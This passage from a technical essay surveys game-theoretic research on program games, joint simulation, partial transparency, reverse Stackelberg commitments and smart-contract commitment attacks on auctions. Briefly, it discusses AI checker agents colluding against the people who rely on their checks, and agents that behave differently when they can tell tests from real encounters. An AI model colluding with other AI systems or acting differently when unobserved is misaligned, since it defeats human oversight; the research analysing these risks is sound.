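The agents could together watch a simulation of their encounter instead of simulating each other separately. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, show that a single simulation would not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who had watched one would know they were in the real encounter, where nobody could respond to their choice, and would defect.

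In their design, the simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so do the agents inside that one. Each attempt to start a simulation has a small chance of failing, say 1 per cent, so the nesting eventually ends. The agents at the deepest level act first. The agents one level up see what those agents did and then act, and so on up to the real agents, whose actions alone determine the payoffs. No agent can tell whether it is real or whether others are watching it.

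Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the chance of another simulation replacing the chance of another round. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection at a deeper level, and defect from then on. If simulations start with probability *p*, an agent about to act is real with probability 1 − *p*. With the payoffs above, it averages 3(1 − *p*) by defecting and gets 2 by cooperating, so it cooperates if *p* is at least one third. The same approach sustains hold and yield in the press-or-hold game if *p* is at least one half, because Column then averages at most 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* by standing, no more than the 3 it gets by yielding.

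Joint simulation has the same selection problem as repeated games. For instance, one agent could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of deeper simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovařík and colleagues expect such unfairness to be limited in practice, because both agents would have to agree to use joint simulation and neither would agree to do worse than without it. By that argument, Column would have no reason to agree in the press-or-hold game, because it already gets 4 when both players choose simultaneously and no outcome gives it more.

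### When programs receive only a belief

Programs seldom have full access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about the other, which assigns a probability to each program in a known library. A fixed rule determines this belief from the program that the other owner submits. If the belief always identifies that program with certainty, the result is Tennenholtz's program game. If every program produces the same belief, the owners are in effect playing the ordinary game.

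Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether an owner can change what its program does without changing what the other program learns. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants. This must hold for every program the player might submit and every belief that program might receive. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Even detailed information about a program's style or origin is then useless if it reveals nothing about what the program will do.

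In the press-or-hold game, this leaves only hold and stand. Under a one-sided version of the theorem, a player with undetectable deviations must play a best response to the other's action in any pure equilibrium. Press and yield therefore requires Column to notice changes in Row's program, because Row would otherwise switch to hold. Hold and yield requires Row to notice changes in Column's program, because Column would otherwise switch to stand.

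Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If an opponent sees only how an agent behaves on a set of test inputs, the agent's owner can make it behave differently on all other inputs. Such tests can deter misbehaviour only if the agent cannot tell the real encounter from a test.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program sees only a number that measures how different the two programs are. For any outcome that gives both players at least their security levels, some measure makes it an equilibrium, even if the measure can take only two values. Under some conditions on the measure, symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff have a unique best equilibrium, which pays both players equally. The press-or-hold game is not symmetric, so this result does not determine who leads in it.

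### How much transparency cooperation needs

To find out how cooperation depends on transparency, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma above for owners who choose from eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the other program cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot |
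| OBot | If the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | If it finds no proof that the other program defects against it |

Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one group, both players always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third group contains a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses randomly among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both programs then cooperate 11 times out of 18, and each player's average payoff is 1.5.

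Every fully cooperative equilibrium needs some DupocBots to deter exploitation. For example, if two thirds of the programs are CooperateBots and one third are DupocBots, DefectBot gets 3 points from each CooperateBot and none from each DupocBot, so it averages 2 points, no more than the cooperators get. With fewer DupocBots in this mixture, DefectBot would average more than the cooperators. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot at least one time in nine.

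Duclaux and colleagues also simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures under the replicator dynamic, in which successful programs spread. All of them ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In 955 populations, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together. The share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent when the researchers added two programs to the library, one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot.

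They then reduced transparency, which they measured as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other's identity that the information removes. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it learns exactly which program it faces. They used two kinds of belief. Programs look alike under behavioural beliefs if they act alike against the library, and under syntactic beliefs if their code is similar.

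Each program also has a caution level. It cooperates if it assigns at least that much probability to facing a program it would cooperate with under full transparency. For example, DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs (CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and its own copy). If it learns nothing about its opponent, it gives these three a combined probability of 37.5 per cent, so at a caution level of 50 per cent it defects against everyone, including its copy.

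At each caution level from 0.5 up, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a particular level of transparency and remained one at every higher level. Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency in steps of 0.01 and found these thresholds:

| Caution level | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
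| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation was an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled among four programs and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time. At a caution level of 1, any remaining doubt prevents cooperation, so only full transparency is enough.

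Identifying a program among eight equally likely ones takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The thresholds are specific to this library, these payoffs and these measures of similarity. They also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DBot and EBot both cooperate with DupocBot, but to prove this, DupocBot would have to prove that one of its own searches fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the length limit. The figures above assume it does not fit. If it does, 95.9 per cent of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency. High levels of partial transparency still lead to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears in separate ranges of low transparency.

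Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about AI agents whose job is to check one another, where cooperating would mean colluding against the people who rely on the checks. For the designer of such a system, a threshold is a limit on how much the agents should be able to learn about each other.

### Why imperfect reading does not undo these equilibria

The programs in these experiments can cooperate fully with less than half the information needed to identify each other, whereas Bagwell's leader loses its advantage with even the slightest reading error when players use pure strategies. Bagwell's follower can dismiss an unexpected reading, but a program that acts on a belief cannot, because its owner has already fixed its response. The program defects if the belief falls below its caution level, however sure the owner was that the other program would cooperate.

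Fixing the response in advance would not be enough if readings contained random errors. Column's owner could submit a program that yields after a "press" reading and stands after a "hold" reading. But each time it misread a pressing Row, it would stand and get 1 instead of 2, so the owner would do better with a program that always yields. Beliefs in Duclaux and colleagues' model have no random errors, because the same program always produces the same belief. In equilibrium, the belief that would trigger defection never arises, so the threat to defect doesn't lower the owner's payoff. If an owner switches to a program that produces such a belief, the other program defects every time.

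Cooperation can survive random errors too, if each program can also detect how the other responds to its readings. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives an example in which cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives the defector 1. Each owner chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference between the programs is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its own program defects 20 per cent of the time, which gains the owner 0.2 points on average. But the gap between the thresholds also makes the other program defect 10 per cent of the time, so the owner loses 0.3 points.

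Errors can still limit how much the programs cooperate. If the errors follow a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player only 2 points, the programs cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium of this kind.

Hold and yield can likewise survive errors in the press-or-hold game if each program threatens to punish a change in the other. Suppose Row's program holds if it recognises the agreed program for Column and otherwise presses, while Column's yields if it recognises the agreed program for Row and otherwise stands. Each reading is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Row averages 5.85 and Column just under 3. Row loses a point whenever a misreading makes it press, so its owner would like to submit a program that always holds. But Column's program would detect the change 95 per cent of the time and stand, leaving Row with an average of 4.1. If Column's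 owner changed its program, Column would average at most 2.05. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, Row cannot read Column's plan, so Column can stop responding to "hold" readings without Row noticing.

Errors are a greater problem for the outcome in which Row presses and Column yields. If Row always presses and Column mistakenly stands 5 per cent of the time, Column averages 1.95, which is less than the 2 it can secure by always yielding. Row has to leave Column slightly more than 2, which it can do by pressing only 94 per cent of the time when it recognises the agreed program and always pressing otherwise. Row then averages about 4.96.

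## Who gains when one agent's program is fixed before the other's?

If the owners of Row and Column submit their programs simultaneously, several outcomes of the press-or-hold game are equilibria, and the owners may aim for different ones. A fixed order removes this uncertainty. Suppose Row's owner deploys a program first and cannot change it. Column's owner reads it, and Row's program sees Column's move before making its own. Row's owner can then deploy the rule "hold if Column yields, press if Column stands". Column gets 3 by yielding and 1 by standing, so it yields, and Row gets 6.

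Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a rule that gives its action for each choice the follower might make, whereas an ordinary leader commits to an action or to fixed odds over its actions. Row only has to threaten to press, so both players do better than under ordinary leadership, where Row does press and gets 5 while Column gets 2. Column still gets less than the 4 it would get if nobody led.

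If Column's owner deploys first, its best program always stands, whatever Row does. Row then holds, and each gets 4. No other program would do better for Column, since 4 is its highest payoff in the game.

Row can get 6 only if its program is fixed and also sees Column's action:

| Row's program | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Sees Column's action, but Row's owner can still change it | Hold and stand | 4, 4 |
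| Is fixed, but does not see Column's action | Press and yield | 5, 2 |
| Is fixed, and sees Column's action | Hold and yield | 6, 3 |

Row is in a strong position when its program is fixed first and it acts last, after seeing Column's action. Acting last doesn't help Row if its owner can still change the program. Once Column has stood, Row gets 4 by holding and only 3 by carrying out its threat, so Column ignores the threat. A fixed program that cannot see Column's action cannot reward Column for yielding, so it has to press at least half the time.

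Reading errors do less harm here than to a plain commitment to press. If Row's program misreads Column's action with probability *e*, Column averages 3 − *e* by yielding and 1 + 3*e* by standing, so it yields as long as *e* is below one half, and Row averages 6 − *e*. If Column is the one that misreads, Bagwell's argument no longer rules out the leader's outcome, because Row's rule already plays hold whenever Column yields. Row holding and Column yielding is therefore an equilibrium in pure strategies, but so is Row holding and Column standing.

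### How much a rule can extract

*Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) proves that a leader with such a rule gets its favourite among the outcomes that give the follower at least its security level. The leader plays its part in that outcome if the follower does. Otherwise, it takes whichever action hurts the follower most, so the follower cannot get more than its security level by refusing. Of the three outcomes that meet both players' security levels (4 for Row and 2 for Column), Row's favourite is (hold, yield) and Column's is (hold, stand).

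A leader never does worse with a rule than with an ordinary commitment, but the follower may. In Averboukh's example, each player picks a number between −1 and 1. The leader's payoff is its own number minus the follower's, and the follower's payoff is the sum of the two. With an ordinary commitment, the leader picks 1 and the follower also picks 1, so the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. With a rule, the leader can commit to pick 1 if the follower picks −1, and to pick −1 otherwise. The follower can then get at most 0, and picking −1 is as good for it as any other choice. If it picks −1, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 0. If the leader demanded −0.99 instead, the follower would strictly prefer to comply, and the leader would still get 1.99.

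The leader can use the same tactic in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays nothing. It can commit to defect if the follower defects, and to cooperate slightly more than a third of the time if the follower cooperates. The follower then averages just above zero by cooperating, so it cooperates, and the leader averages almost 2.67. Column avoids this in the press-or-hold game only because Row's favourite outcome happens to give Column 3. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which a learning agent came to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

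Some rules put the leader at risk. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) calls a rule safe if its owner gets at least their security level whatever the other player does. Cooperating only with a cooperator is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row's rule is not safe, because if Column stands anyway, Row has to press and gets 3 instead of the 4 it could have secured. Row's owner should therefore make sure that Column has read and understood the rule.

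### Contracts that remove moves

Smart contracts come close to being the fixed, readable programs that this theory requires. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Its author cannot change it after deployment, other users can read it, and it can hold money and pay it out according to its rules.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model what happens when players can deploy such contracts before a game. They represent the game as a tree where each branching point belongs to one player and each branch is a move. A player deploys a contract by cutting branches at its own branching points, which rules out those moves. It must leave itself at least one move at every point and make the same cuts at points it cannot tell apart.

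Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate the model with a player who holds a coin and can give it to a second player, who can then start a nuclear war. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never start the war. If the second player can deploy a contract that commits it to start the war unless it receives the coin, the first player hands the coin over. Their earlier paper, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), gives the everyday example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and releases them only for a payment.

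One contract gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. If both players can deploy contracts, one after the other, the first contract can make different cuts for each contract that the second player might deploy, and the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Applied to the press-or-hold game, the model gives these payoffs when each player sees any earlier contract or action:

| Who can deploy a contract | Row acts first | Both act at once | Column acts first |
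|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only Row | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 6, 3 |
| Only Column | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Row, then Column | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Column, then Row | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

If only Row has a contract, Row does best when Column acts first, because the contract can then respond to Column's action. If only Column has one and Row acts first, Column commits to stand even if Row presses. Standing against a press would leave Column one point worse off, but Row holds instead, so Column's payoff rises from 2 to 4. A follower can thus take over the leader's role by committing to a response that would otherwise be irrational.

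Once both players have contracts, the order of their actions no longer matters. Even if Row has to act first, its contract can commit it to hold if Column's contract rules out standing, and to press otherwise. Row effectively still acts last, because its contract settles its action only after Column's contract is in place.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that being able to deploy the first contract is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy one that rules out none of its moves. By contrast, a player who must show its coin first in matching pennies loses, because it can't leave its choice open.

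Whoever decides the order of the contracts therefore has great influence. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* treats the order as random. If Row and Column were equally likely to come first, Row would average 5 and Column 3.5. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues point out that whoever arranges the transactions in a block can simulate the pending ones and insert its own just before or after them. They also expect agents to compete to be the leader, for instance by stopping a mediator from receiving other agents' commitments.

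With three agents, one threat can defeat another. In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, agent A goes left or right. If it goes left, agent C chooses between outcomes 1 and 2, and if it goes right, agent B chooses between outcomes 3 and 4. Their rankings are:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
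| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Without contracts, A goes right and B chooses outcome 3, and no single contract changes this. But if A and then B can deploy contracts, A can threaten to go left unless B commits to outcome 4, A's favourite. If A went left, C would choose outcome 2, which is B's worst, so B commits to outcome 4.

C can prevent this if its contract comes before the other two. It commits to choose outcome 1 if A makes the threat, and since B prefers 1 to 4, the threat fails. If C's contract comes last, C cannot prevent it, because B knows that C will choose outcome 2, which suits C better.

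### How a first committer can turn a market

Suppose three buyers bid for two identical items. The buyers value an item at $60, $80 and $100, and they know one another's values. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. In ordinary play, the $80 and $100 buyers each bid just over $60, because the third buyer will not go higher than $60. They gain about $20 and $40, and the seller earns about $120.

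Now suppose the $100 buyer deploys the first contract. It will bid two cents if both other buyers commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise it will bid just over $60 as before. If the others agree, the $100 buyer gets an item for two cents and the other two enter a lottery for the remaining one. The $80 buyer then gains $40 on average instead of $20, and the $60 buyer gains $30 instead of nothing, so both agree. The seller earns three cents.

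In the simplest case from *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), the first buyer to commit threatens only to bid as it would have anyway, and all three buyers gain at the seller's expense.

A buyer with less at stake can lead too, but may need a harsher threat. If the values are $25, $50 and $75, the $25 buyer can threaten to bid just over $50, more than the item is worth to it. The $75 buyer would gain only $25 if the leader carried out the threat, so it accepts the lottery, which is worth $37.50 on average, instead of the $50 it would have gained in ordinary play.

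The attack works if the buyers' values are close enough, because a buyer who values an item far more than the others would rather pay for it than risk a lottery. The leader can recruit a few such buyers by promising them items outside the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions with up to about 53 per cent more buyers than items. It also works when winners pay the highest losing bid, and under the fee system of the Ethereum blockchain, where users bid for space in the next block. The analysis assumes that buyers know one another's values and are indifferent to risk. Buyers who dislike risk would be harder to draw into a lottery.

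The agent that commits first can also be a seller. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, imagine a buyer walking past a row of vendors who sell identical ice lollies. Suppose a lolly is worth $1 to the buyer at the first stall and 10 per cent less at each later one. Without commitments, the first vendor can charge no more than 10 cents, because the second would cut its price to zero rather than lose the sale.

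The vendor with the first contract commits to give its lollies away if any other vendor commits to a price below $1. The others would then sell nothing if they undercut $1, so they lose nothing by committing to $1. The buyer has no better offer and pays the first vendor the full dollar. The other vendors and the buyer are indifferent about complying, but small payments would persuade them.

The vendors stand for the parties that assemble blocks and profit from users' currency trades. In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach thought nobody could yet deploy this attack, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions. They worried about what more capable blockchains would allow.

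### What makes a game immune

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* calls a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make commitments, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The press-or-hold game is not resilient. A game is resilient if all players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium. In other games, an attacker needs two things to gain from commitment: an outcome it prefers to the equilibrium and a threat strong enough to make the others accept it. A designer can therefore protect the game by removing either the outcome or the threat.

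Landis and Schwartzbach compare two designs for an escrow, which holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one design, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the escrow checks the item against the fingerprint, and the buyer loses its deposit if they match.

Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. A seller with the first contract can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to filing a dispute even if the right item arrives. If the buyer gives in, it gets the item, pays 60 and loses the deposit, which leaves it 20 ahead. It gives in because refusing would only get its money back. The seller earns no more than from an honest sale. This counts as an attack only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an otherwise indifferent player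 prefers to harm the other.

The attack also fails if the buyer cannot commit. The seller has to send an item before the buyer accepts or disputes it, so the seller can make its choice depend on the buyer's response only if the buyer has committed to that response in advance. This buyer would be better off without the ability to commit. Column, in contrast, gets 3 instead of 2 if it can commit when Row leads and acts first.

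The other design sends disputes to an arbitrator who is wrong less than half the time. The seller has nothing to gain by provoking a false dispute, because the arbitrator might wrongly side with the buyer. The threat of a false dispute is also too weak to make the buyer comply. This design is resilient whichever side commits first.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game which is resilient when a given number of players can commit stays resilient when fewer can, so a designer should test the case where every agent can commit. Testing one agent at a time is not enough, since both escrows withstand any single contract.

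### Finding the best commitment

An agent that wants to lead has to work out which commitment to make, and listing all the options is impractical even in fairly small games. At a decision point with two moves, a player can keep both or rule out either one, so 100 such points allow up to 3¹⁰⁰ different commitments, a number with 48 digits.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a much faster method for games with two contracts in which players see all earlier moves. It works backwards from the ends of the game tree, recording which outcomes the first committer could bring about from each point. At the other player's branching points, the first committer can steer play down one branch only if it can threaten that player with something worse on the other. At its own branching points, it can choose either branch, or use a bad outcome on one of them as a threat to secure a better outcome elsewhere.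 At the start of the tree, the first committer picks its favourite of the outcomes recorded there. The number of steps grows roughly with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of endings.

Hidden moves and additional contracts make the problem much harder. With three players and hidden moves, finding the equilibrium is NP-complete even if only one player can deploy a contract. Each further contract adds a layer of reasoning, because the first player to commit needs a contract that works against every contract the next player might deploy, allowing for whatever later players might do. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if all moves are visible, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach conjecture that the problem is NP-complete for three contracts with visible moves.

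These results describe the worst case, but a leader may need only a simple contract. The auction contract is a few lines long no matter how many buyers there are. Landis and Schwartzbach note that a contract can require one exact program text and punish any other. The leader therefore doesn't have to analyze every program a follower might deploy, which no program can do in general.

An agent in a large market therefore cannot count on finding the best commitment, but it may well find a profitable one. A market's designer must show that no attack exists, which is harder. For two agents who see all moves, the designer can run the fast method twice, once with each agent committing first. For three agents with hidden moves, checking resilience is NP-hard even if only one of them can commit.

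### Promising to pay

Row can also lead by offering money instead of making threats. Suppose the payoffs are in money, and Row commits to pay Column 1.01 for yielding. When both then choose simultaneously, Row still does better by holding, whatever Column does. Column now gets 4.01 by yielding to a holding Row and 4 by standing, so it yields, and Row gets 4.99. Compared with the outcome when Row commits to press, Row gets almost as much and Column gets twice as much. Both also do better than in simultaneous play without a commitment. No threat could achieve this, because Column already gets 4 there and can never get more without payments.

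Some leaders need to combine payments with a commitment to odds. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Leader plays J | Leader plays K |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays X | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Follower plays Y | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Follower plays Z | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays K, the follower plays Y, and the leader gets nothing. The leader wants the follower to play X, so it commits to playing J a third of the time, which makes Y less attractive, and to paying the follower 1 whenever the outcome is K and X, which makes X as good as Z. The follower then averages two thirds from any of its three actions. If it breaks the tie by playing X, the leader averages one third after the payment. Neither randomizing nor paying would give the leader a positive payoff on its own.

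Promises of payment can also support threats. When three players commit in sequence, the leader can promise the third player an enormous sum for punishing the second if the second departs from the leader's plan. The second player complies, so the leader never has to pay. The promise must still be credible. In the smart-contract design that Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch, a player's deposit limits what its contract can spend, so a leader would have to deposit the whole sum even though it expects to get it back.

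Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can efficiently find the leader's best combination of payments and odds of playing each action in two-player games. With three players who commit in sequence, it can do so if each commits to a single action, but the problem is NP-hard if they can commit to odds. The problem is also NP-hard if only the leader commits and the other two then play simultaneously, even when the leader has one action and chooses only the payments.

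If both players can commit to payments, the player who commits first can demand money as well as offer it. Row can threaten to press unless Column commits to yield and to pay Row just under one point. Column would get 2 by refusing, so it agrees, and Row ends up with about 7 and Column with about 2. If Column commits first, it can threaten to stand unless Row commits to hold and to pay Column just under two points for yielding. Row would get 4 by refusing, so it agrees, and Row ends up with about 4 and Column with about 5.

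In both cases the players reach the highest total in the game, 9 points, and the first committer keeps almost everything above the other's security level. Payments therefore make committing first more valuable. Row's gain from committing first rather than second rises from 2 points to 3, and Column's rises from 1 point to 3.

Splitting commitments into small steps could protect whoever does not go first. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies players who take turns making small commitments to pay one another before a game begins. Starting from a Nash equilibrium that meets a technical condition, they can divide the highest possible total in any way that leaves everyone better off than in that equilibrium. In the press-or-hold game, this would mean dividing the 9 points so that both players get more than 4. If the players can only commit to destroying their own money,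 they can still reach any outcome that is better for everyone than the equilibrium. That would not help Row and Column, because without payments no outcome is better for both than hold and stand.

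## When is it better not to look, or not to be read accurately?

Once Row's program is in place, reading it never hurts Column. But Column loses when Row's owner expects it to look, because the owner then deploys a program that presses. Column gets 2 points instead of the 4 it would get if Row were sure that nobody would look.

Kovařík and colleagues give a simple case, which they call the commitment game. The simulator's payoff comes first:

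| | Other player plays L | Other player plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The other player gets one point more from L than from R, whatever the simulator does. Without simulation it therefore plays L and the simulator replies with D, which gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. If the simulator is sure to simulate, the other player commits to R. The simulator's best reply is then U, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. The game works like press-or-hold, with R as pressing and the simulator in Column's position.

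The simulator can end up worse off even if it receives a subsidy for simulating. Suppose the subsidy is half a point each time. Simulating is then its best option whatever the other player does, so the other player plays R and the simulator gets 1.5 points, less than the 2 it would have had without the subsidy. The simulator gains only if the subsidy is more than one point.

If there is no penalty for simulating, the outcome in which the simulator gets 2 points is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that the other player plays R by mistake, the simulator does better by simulating than by playing D blindly, and if it always simulates, the other player has a reason to play R. With a penalty of 0.1 points, there are three equilibria, in which the simulator gets 2, 1.8 and 0.95 points. It gets 2 only in the equilibrium where it never simulates, which is the only one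 left once the penalty exceeds two thirds of a point. A larger penalty may therefore leave the simulator better off.

### Strong predictors and simple opponents

A reader can lose in this way to an opponent much less capable than itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight:

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
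| Player drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, a one-line program that always drives straight gets 3 against any opponent that reads it and best-responds, while the opponent gets 1. A comment under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this to playing Chicken with God, who foresees that the human will not swerve and so has to swerve himself. If neither driver could foresee the other's move, there would be an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time and averages 1.5.

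A related puzzle in decision theory builds on Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. In Gary Drescher's variant, "agent simulates predictor", the predictor cannot run the agent but understands how it reasons, and the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor. The agent can therefore work out what is in the second box before it chooses. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor anticipates this and leaves the second box empty, whereas an agent with too little computing power to run the predictor might have got the $1,000,000.

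*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyses two formal versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. In one, the agent uses the standard axioms of set theory but considers only proofs up to a fixed length. The predictor uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic, with no limit on proof length. The agent can prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, and therefore that it will take one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will. The agent takes one box and gets the million.

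The second version swaps the two proof systems. The agent can now search without limit, but it cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It takes both boxes and finds the second one empty. So the agent does badly when it can calculate the prediction but cannot prove that the prediction depends on its choice. One commenter notes that taking both boxes might be right for an agent in that position.

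The main decision theories disagree about what to do:

| Decision theory | Ranks options by | Contents unknown | Contents worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What each action would cause | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Evidential | How good the news of each action would be | One box | Both boxes |
| Updateless | Which policy looked best before the agent learned anything | One box | One box |

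An evidential agent should therefore avoid running the predictor, because the agent takes one box only while it doesn't know the contents. An updateless agent can look safely, and proponents of functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, likewise hold that free information never has negative value for an agent that follows their theory.

In Chicken, a causal or evidential agent swerves once it has read a program that drives straight. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) could base its choice on why the program drives straight. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one participant argues that such an agent should swerve for a madman but crash into a clever opponent that turned itself into a madman to exploit it. If opponents expect the crash, they have no reason to turn themselves into madmen.

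Another participant replies that this would require an agent to ignore the results of its own calculations as well as its observations, and that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general. In one example from the discussion, a human plays Chicken against a proof-searching version of UDT that has far more computing power. The human drives straight, expecting the program to simulate this and swerve, which it does. In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant agrees that updatelessness is right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible by its initial beliefs, but sees other reasons against it.

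A simpler approach works for Column in the press-or-hold game. If Column's program always stands and Row knows this, Column can read Row's code without harm, because Row gains nothing by pressing. An agent that cannot bind itself to ignore what it reads can refuse to look instead.

### Choosing not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people understand the value of staying ignorant. They had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen bargain over 100 points in pairs, with new random pairings in each of 15 rounds. Player A demanded a number of points, then player B did. If the demands totaled 100 or less, each player got their demand. Otherwise, both got nothing.

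If B sees A's demand first, B's best response is to take whatever is left, so a selfish A should demand 99 or 100. If A knows that B will not look, the natural outcome is an equal split. In the main version, B decided in advance whether to see A's demand, and A learned B's decision before making the demand. In another version, B also decided in advance, but A did not learn the decision. In a third, B decided only after A had made the demand.

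When A could see whether B had chosen to look, fewer than 40 per cent of the B players chose not to look in the first round. That share rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round and ended above 85 per cent, with an average of 70.7 per cent. When A could not see B's choice, B could gain nothing by not looking, and on average only 18.2 per cent avoided it. When B chose after A had made a demand, 11.2 per cent avoided looking. Most people knew from the start to look in the cases where ignorance could not help them, but needed several rounds to learn not to look when it could. Those who had earned more by not looking were more likely to do it again.

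The average results were:

| Situation | A's demand | B's demand | A earned | B earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B did not look, and A knew | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B looked, and A knew | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B always saw the demand | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| B did not look, but A did not know | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

Not looking earned B about 15 points more if A knew about it, but it reduced B's earnings if A didn't know, because the two demands then often added up to more than 100. The benefit was smaller than the theory predicts because A players seldom demanded nearly everything. They had reason to hold back, since 70 per cent of the B players who always saw the demand responded to a demand for 80 by asking for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. An agent in B's role that always accepted what was left would have more to gain from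 not looking than these people did.

In the earlier experiment with firms that could choose when to produce, people were slower to learn that waiting was a mistake. Poulsen and Roos suggest that people see the value of commitment more easily in a simple bargaining game than in a market where they also have to learn how output affects profit.

### Could an agent prove that it had not looked?

In Copenhagen, the software enforced B's decision and told A about it, but an AI agent would have to prove that it had not read the other agent's program. Logs from Column's own machine would not be convincing proof, because its owner could have read Row's program elsewhere and adjusted Column to suit. Row also has a reason to send Column its code even if Column doesn't want it.

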